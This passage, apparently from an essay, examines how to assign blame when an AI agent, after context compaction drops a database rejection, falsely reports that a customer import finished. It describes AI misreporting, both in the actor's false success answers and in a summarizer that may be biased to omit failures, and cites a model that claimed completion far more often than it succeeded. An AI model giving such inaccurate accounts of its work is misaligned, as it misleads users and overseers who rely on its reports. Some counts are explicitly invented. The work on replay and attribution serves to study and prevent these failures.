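The summarizer left out the rejection and the actor then gave a false answer, but this doesn't prove that the omission caused the answer. The actor might have said the same thing if it had seen the rejection. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's history for its behavior should test the claim by replay. The tester restores the agent's state at the relevant moment, changes only the history and lets the agent continue. More often, a person or a model reads the finished transcript and names a cause, but reading can't distinguish a cause from an event that only came before the failure.

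For the import, a tester would restore the database and the agent's context at step 75, ask the user's question again and vary what the actor reads about the first 60 steps. It could read the full history, the actual summary, or the summary with one sentence restored: "The database rejected 312 records and the retry failed." As a control, the tester also adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length, in case any extra sentence makes the actor more careful. Here are invented counts for two different models in the actor's role, with 200 replays for each entry:

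| What the actor reads about the first 60 steps | False answers, Actor A | False answers, Actor B |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 24 | 152 |
| Actual summary | 164 | 160 |
| Summary with the rejection restored | 16 | 148 |
| Summary with an irrelevant sentence added | 160 | 158 |

Restoring one omitted sentence cuts Actor A's false answers from 164 to 16, while adding an irrelevant sentence hardly changes the number, so the omission caused most of them. Even with the full history, Actor A answers falsely 24 times, perhaps because so much later work follows the rejection. If compaction never prevents a false answer, it accounts for about 140 of the 164. Actor B says at least 74 percent of the time that all the records are in, whatever it has read. Blaming the omission for Actor B's answer would therefore be a mistake, even though the summarizer left out the same fact.

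A replay from step 75 measures only how the omission affects the answer. If the rejection had still been in view after step 60, the agent might have repaired the import before anyone asked about it. To find out, the tester would have to start the replay at step 60.

A restored state can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes failed at random, then continued from each one with a fixed script. At a failure rate of 20 percent, five restored copies of a state always agreed with one another, but in 20 of the 24 cases they differed from the original run because the snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers. Once the snapshots included it, all 24 matched. So before comparing summaries, a tester should check that replays with the actual summary behave like the original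 run.

The false answer also depended on the actor, since "run" doesn't mean "complete". Suppose the tester tries the restored sentence and an instruction to count the rows before answering, separately and together. Actor A answers falsely 82 percent of the time with neither change, 8 percent with only the sentence, 4 percent with only the instruction and 2 percent with both. The sentence alone removes 74 points and the instruction alone removes 78. These add up to 152 points, but the two changes together remove only 80.

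Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deals with this double counting by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what each factor contributes with and without the other:

$$\phi_{\text{omission}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(82-8)+(4-2)\big] = 38$$

$$\phi_{\text{no count}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(82-4)+(8-2)\big] = 42$$

The shares now add up to 80. Shah tested the method on a simulated agent whose outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and the method gave the steps nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. But these shares divide up a difference in frequency and don't measure blame. In a burglary, the method might also give about half each to the burglar and the unlocked door, but we wouldn't split the prison sentence between the burglar and the homeowner.

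### Asking a model which step went wrong

Replay takes hundreds of model calls and a saved state, so companies will often prefer to have a model read the transcript and identify what caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first well-known test of this, Who&When. Three experts reviewed 184 failures of multi-agent systems and marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best automated accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step. The experts themselves were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own annotations.

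Results have since improved a lot. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the responsible agent in 72.3 percent of the same failures and the responsible step in 52.7 percent. On text cases from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, the figures were 85.4 and 80.3 percent. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. The Who&When Pro labels therefore rest on an experiment, though inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. When a transcript is long, DeFA shows the model one segment in full and summaries of the others. This is awkward when investigating compaction, because one of those summaries could drop the 312 records and repeat the failure under investigation.

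Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, warn that high scores can result from the position of the labels. On the test sets they examined, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Only 66 of the 596 failures in their own collection had such a step, because most of the agents had stopped before finishing. In the import run, the last step is the actor's answer, so the rule would attribute the failure to the actor in all three variants.

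More careful rules disagree with one another. If the import was repairable, the definition behind Who&When selects the point after step 41 where the agent gave up on the rejected records and moved on to the reports. Shah instead looks for the latest step at which deciding again could still change the outcome. With Actor A that is step 75, because 36 of its 200 replays with the actual summary didn't end in a false answer. Neither rule selects the summarizer at step 60, although restoring one sentence to its summary removed nine tenths of the false answers. Which step such a tool marks as responsible therefore depends partly on a convention.

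*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses no labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and the agent then continues from that point. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with replaying its original action. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them, and 5 of the failures could not be repaired by any model. A successful repair shows where an intervention could have worked, which may not be where the first error occurred.

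Direct tests of compaction give more reason for caution, because they show that a run's outcome alone isn't enough to tell whether a compaction was harmful. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, restored an agent's state at 197 compactions and, for each, let it continue nine times with the original context and nine times with the compacted one. Of the 67 compactions in failed runs, 43 left the success rate unchanged, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. Of the 130 in successful runs, 27 lowered it.

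Results from a small number of replays can also be misleading. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, released a larger set of such comparisons, with three to five replays on each side. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?*, found that 344 of the 590 compactions in that set were followed by more failed or repeated calls. But when they split each compaction's replays in half, the results from the two halves correlated at only 0.40. A company that replays one incident five times could easily blame a summary that did no harm.

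### Who could have prevented it?

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) has a section titled "Assign responsibility only where control exists", which is a sensible rule for deciding whose job something was. Four parties had some control over the import, though one company can be more than one of them. Anthropic, for instance, develops both the Claude models and the Claude Code harness.

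The model developer decides what training rewards, so it is the only party that can train out a bias in the summaries. It is also usually the only one with the records to show whether training rewarded leaving out failures. It can run the paired-transcript test before release and publish the results. It doesn't control the summarizer prompt in a customer's harness.

The harness developer controls the prompt, the threshold and which text is kept word for word. Some prompts are much stricter than Anthropic's default. *FOCUS* (2026) prints one that warns the summarizer that "anything you leave out is gone for good" and forbids it to present a code location as verified when it wasn't. Min and Chen report that Hermes, another agent program, puts a notice before each summary telling the agent to treat it as background and not as instructions. That should help with an invented to-do, but an actor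 can treat "The customer import was run" as background and still conclude that the import succeeded. Min and Chen also deleted unsupported entries, but deletion can't add an entry that the summarizer never wrote.

The actor might rely less on the summary if it appeared to come from another source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment with math and logic problems in which the same wrong claim appeared either as the model's own thought or as a message from a user, tool or memory. The model explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared as a message. But when the error is an omission, the summary has no wrong sentence for the actor to correct.

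A more dependable safeguard would bypass the summarizer. The harness already receives error messages from tools, so ordinary code could keep a list of the unresolved ones and attach it to every summary. The rejection would then have reached step 75 even in the deliberate variant. The list would still miss failures that a tool reports as successes.

The deploying organization decides what work to give the agent, whether to keep transcripts and what has to happen before anyone relies on a report. In Jarmak's design, an agent can report its work only as ready for checking, and the work counts as complete only when independent evidence confirms it. Jarmak gives an example from 1,750 runs by four models, in which one model submitted work in every trial but an outside check found that it had solved only 44 percent of the tasks. For the import, a row count would have been a sufficient check. An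 organization that deletes its transcripts can't replay the run, so it loses the best evidence that someone else was at fault.

It could have a second model watch the agent, but a model that explains failures well may not be good at preventing them. In Canale and Soulis's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 points when it saw each failed run afterwards, but by only 30.6 points on the same runs when it had to step in as they happened, without knowing they would fail.

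The user has the least control. The user could ask at the start to hear about every failed step, but summarizers often drop instructions about how to work. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found 35.9 percent of such instructions missing from the next summary. The user would do better to ask, just before relying on the answer, how many of the 12,000 records are in the database, since that is hard to answer without counting. A user who forwards the reports to the board also owes the board some care.

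How much the customer controls can depend on the product's design. A customer who receives a summary only in encrypted form can't read it, so they can't be responsible for checking it, though they can still be responsible for checking the database.

### Blame without awareness

A party can fail at its job without deserving blame, for example if it couldn't have known that anything was wrong. Philosophers disagree about how far this excuses self-deceivers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy argues that if self-deception is only motivated bias, self-deceivers are rarely responsible for it, because they don't know when the bias is operating or which beliefs it affects and so can't curb it. He takes his test of control from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold a person responsible for an act if the mechanism that produced it can respond to good reasons for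 acting otherwise.

Dana Nelkin replies that the test should apply mainly to the person, not the mechanism. A bias may not respond to reasons, but the person who has it may still be able to notice how much she wants something to be true, and then look harder at the evidence. Nelkin thinks that whether the person is culpably negligent depends on details of the case, such as how much was at stake and how difficult it would have been to take more care.

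In the tilt variant, Levy's argument excuses the summarizer, because its tendency operates without appearing in its reasoning. The argument is a weaker excuse for the developer, which can't see the bias operating in every summary either, but knows what it rewarded and can test for the result. Like Nelkin's self-deceiver, the developer can take special care where it has reason to expect trouble. Developers can no longer say that nobody has measured what summaries lose, though nobody has yet measured a bias against failures in particular.

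How much care we should expect also depends on the possible harm. The Encyclopedia cites Elizabeth Linehan's view that we should scrutinize the beliefs that guide our actions in proportion to the harm those actions could do to others. An agent needs an audit if its reports may lead someone to close an office, but not if it only loses a movie title.

Could the actor itself be culpably ignorant? Actor A avoided the false answer in 36 of 200 replays, so it seems to have some capacity for caution. But blame normally requires someone who understands why a false report wrongs people and can answer for it afterwards. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti, also discussed in the Encyclopedia, points to the regret and shame that self-deceivers feel once they see what they have done. Once the actor's call has ended, a later call can only apologize for something another call did. A developer doesn't need to blame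 anyone to train the model to count rows next time.

### Many hands and empty hands

Inside each company, the work was divided among people as well as between model calls. An engineer wrote the compaction prompt, another team designed the reward, an administrator shortened the retention period to save money, and a manager waived the row count because the deadline was close. In "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same problem in government, where many officials contribute to a decision and it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it.

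Thompson held that individuals stay responsible for what they contributed unless they have an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the collective as a whole. On this view, the engineer's prompt doesn't excuse the manager, because the row count would have revealed the error whatever the prompt said, and the manager knew what the check was for. The engineer has a better excuse if she reasonably believed that a later check would catch omissions, and a weaker one if she never asked whether there would be one.

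Andreas Matthias worried that sometimes nobody would be responsible. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), he argued that if a machine keeps learning in use, its maker can't predict what it will do and so can't fairly be held responsible for it. A language model's parameters stay fixed during a run like the import, so the model doesn't quite fit his description. But the developer didn't write the tendencies that training produced, and may not know about them.

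For most false reports after compaction, there is no such gap. A developer can predict that a summarizer will drop some facts without knowing which ones, just as a warehouse owner can prepare for a fire without knowing where it will start. A gap is more plausible if the summarizer hides failures only under conditions that no reasonable test would have covered. Even then, the law can make a company pay when no one was at fault, as it sometimes does for defective products.

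List and Pettit offer another way to avoid a gap, by holding the group itself responsible. In *Group Agency*, they say that the group must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and access to evidence to judge its options, and have the control to choose between them. A company can meet these conditions even if none of its employees deserves much blame. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the prosecutions failed.

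The import run meets these conditions less well than the company does. It faces a choice that matters, since a false report can hurt people. But by step 75 it has usually lost the rejection message, and the harness controls what it loses. Even in the searchable setup, it is doubtful that the run understands its evidence well enough to judge right and wrong.

### What does an organization know?

Courts have long had rules for deciding what an organization knows when its members know different things. They developed these rules for people, so applying them to a summarizer and an actor is only an analogy unless a court or statute has extended them to AI.

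The most basic rule is imputation. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential American summary of the law, a company generally counts as knowing a fact that an employee knows if the fact matters to the employee's duties. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by keeping the clerk who hears complaints from talking to the clerk who reassures customers. By analogy, the deploying organization has known about the 312 records since step 41, and compaction doesn't undo that knowledge. But the *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense, so it doesn't directly impute what a program "knows" to anyone.

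In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a deal. Two parties' software had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the court had to determine whether one side had known that the other was making a mistake. It looked to the knowledge of the person who wrote the trading program, relying on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing with the same input. Nobody writes a language model's behavior rule by rule, so this approach doesn't transfer easily to a summarizer.

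In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court went further than ordinary imputation. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by giving a teller several checks at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals to the government and didn't. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a second employee knew another, the bank knew both. The appeals court upheld the convictions, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among employees as they divide work.

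This collective knowledge doctrine isn't needed for the original import, because the summarizer alone had the rejection in its context. The doctrine would matter if no single call had all the relevant information. Suppose an early call's context states that the customer file contains 12,000 records. After compaction, a later call counts 11,688 rows but no longer has the file's size in its context. Neither call has enough information to show that records are missing, but the organization could work it out from the two numbers.

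Critics object that adding up innocent people's knowledge doesn't produce a guilty mind. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argue this in "The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge" (1997) and attribute the bank's conviction to willful blindness. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), another federal appeals court rejected collective knowledge as a way to prove that a company had knowingly made false claims for government money. The objection seems right for the import too. Combining the two numbers shows that the organization had the information, but not that anyone meant to mislead the user. Even in the bank's case, the jury had to find that the bank had broken the law willfully, which was a separate question from what it knew.

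The innocent agent doctrine fits the deliberate variant more closely. If someone commits a crime by using a person who doesn't know what is going on, the law treats her as having committed it herself. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse poison and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, where a small child found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was still guilty of murder. The actor passes on the false report as innocently as the child passed on the poison. But the doctrine requires a guilty person behind the innocent one, and the law doesn't treat a summarizer as a person. It would apply more naturally if a manager had ordered the harness developer to strip out failures so that the agent would reassure customers, because both calls would then be the manager's instruments.

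A customer may not need any of these doctrines to win compensation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could travel first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia instead held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The ruling didn't depend on what the chatbot knew or intended. It doesn't bind other courts, but it did apply an old rule directly to AI.

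Since January 2026, California law has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm, so a replay like the one with Actors A and B could become evidence.

### From variant to responsible party

Except in the row for Actor B, the table assumes that replay has shown that the omission was a cause of the false report. It assigns moral responsibility according to each actor's control, but a court could divide the costs differently, for instance because of a contract.

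| Case | Who mainly has to answer for it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Space variant | Deploying organization and harness developer | They could expect lost details, and a row count or error list would have caught this one |
| Tilt variant | Model developer, and the deploying organization for the missing check | Only the developer controls the reward and can inspect its effects |
| Deliberate variant | Model developer, and the harness developer if its prompt encouraged the omission | They shaped the summarizer, which can't itself compensate anyone |
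| Two-model setup | Also whoever chose the summarizer | A different choice might have kept the rejection |
| Searchable setup | Also whoever let the actor answer without a search | The evidence was one query away |
| Actor B, which answers falsely with or without the omission | The developer of the actor's model and the deploying organization | Restoring the rejection hardly changes the answer |
| A manager orders the omission | The manager and the company | Both calls are instruments of a human deception |

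Calling the run self-deceived doesn't change the responsibilities in the table, because they depend on what people outside the run could have done, and the label only describes how parts of the run relate to one another. If the run were itself a moral agent, the table might need to include it, but the companies would still be responsible for the prompts, rewards and checks they controlled.

The searchable setup comes closest to an exception. If an actor searches its transcript for everything except bad news, instructing it to search may not be enough, and the model developer, who can change the training, has to do more of the work. But the responsibility shifts because of the pattern of searches, and would shift whether we called that pattern self-deception, deception or neither.

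The label could still affect how people react. Saying that someone deceived himself often partly excuses him, because it presents him as a victim too. A company that says its agent deceived itself may get some of the same sympathy, even though the company could have counted the rows.
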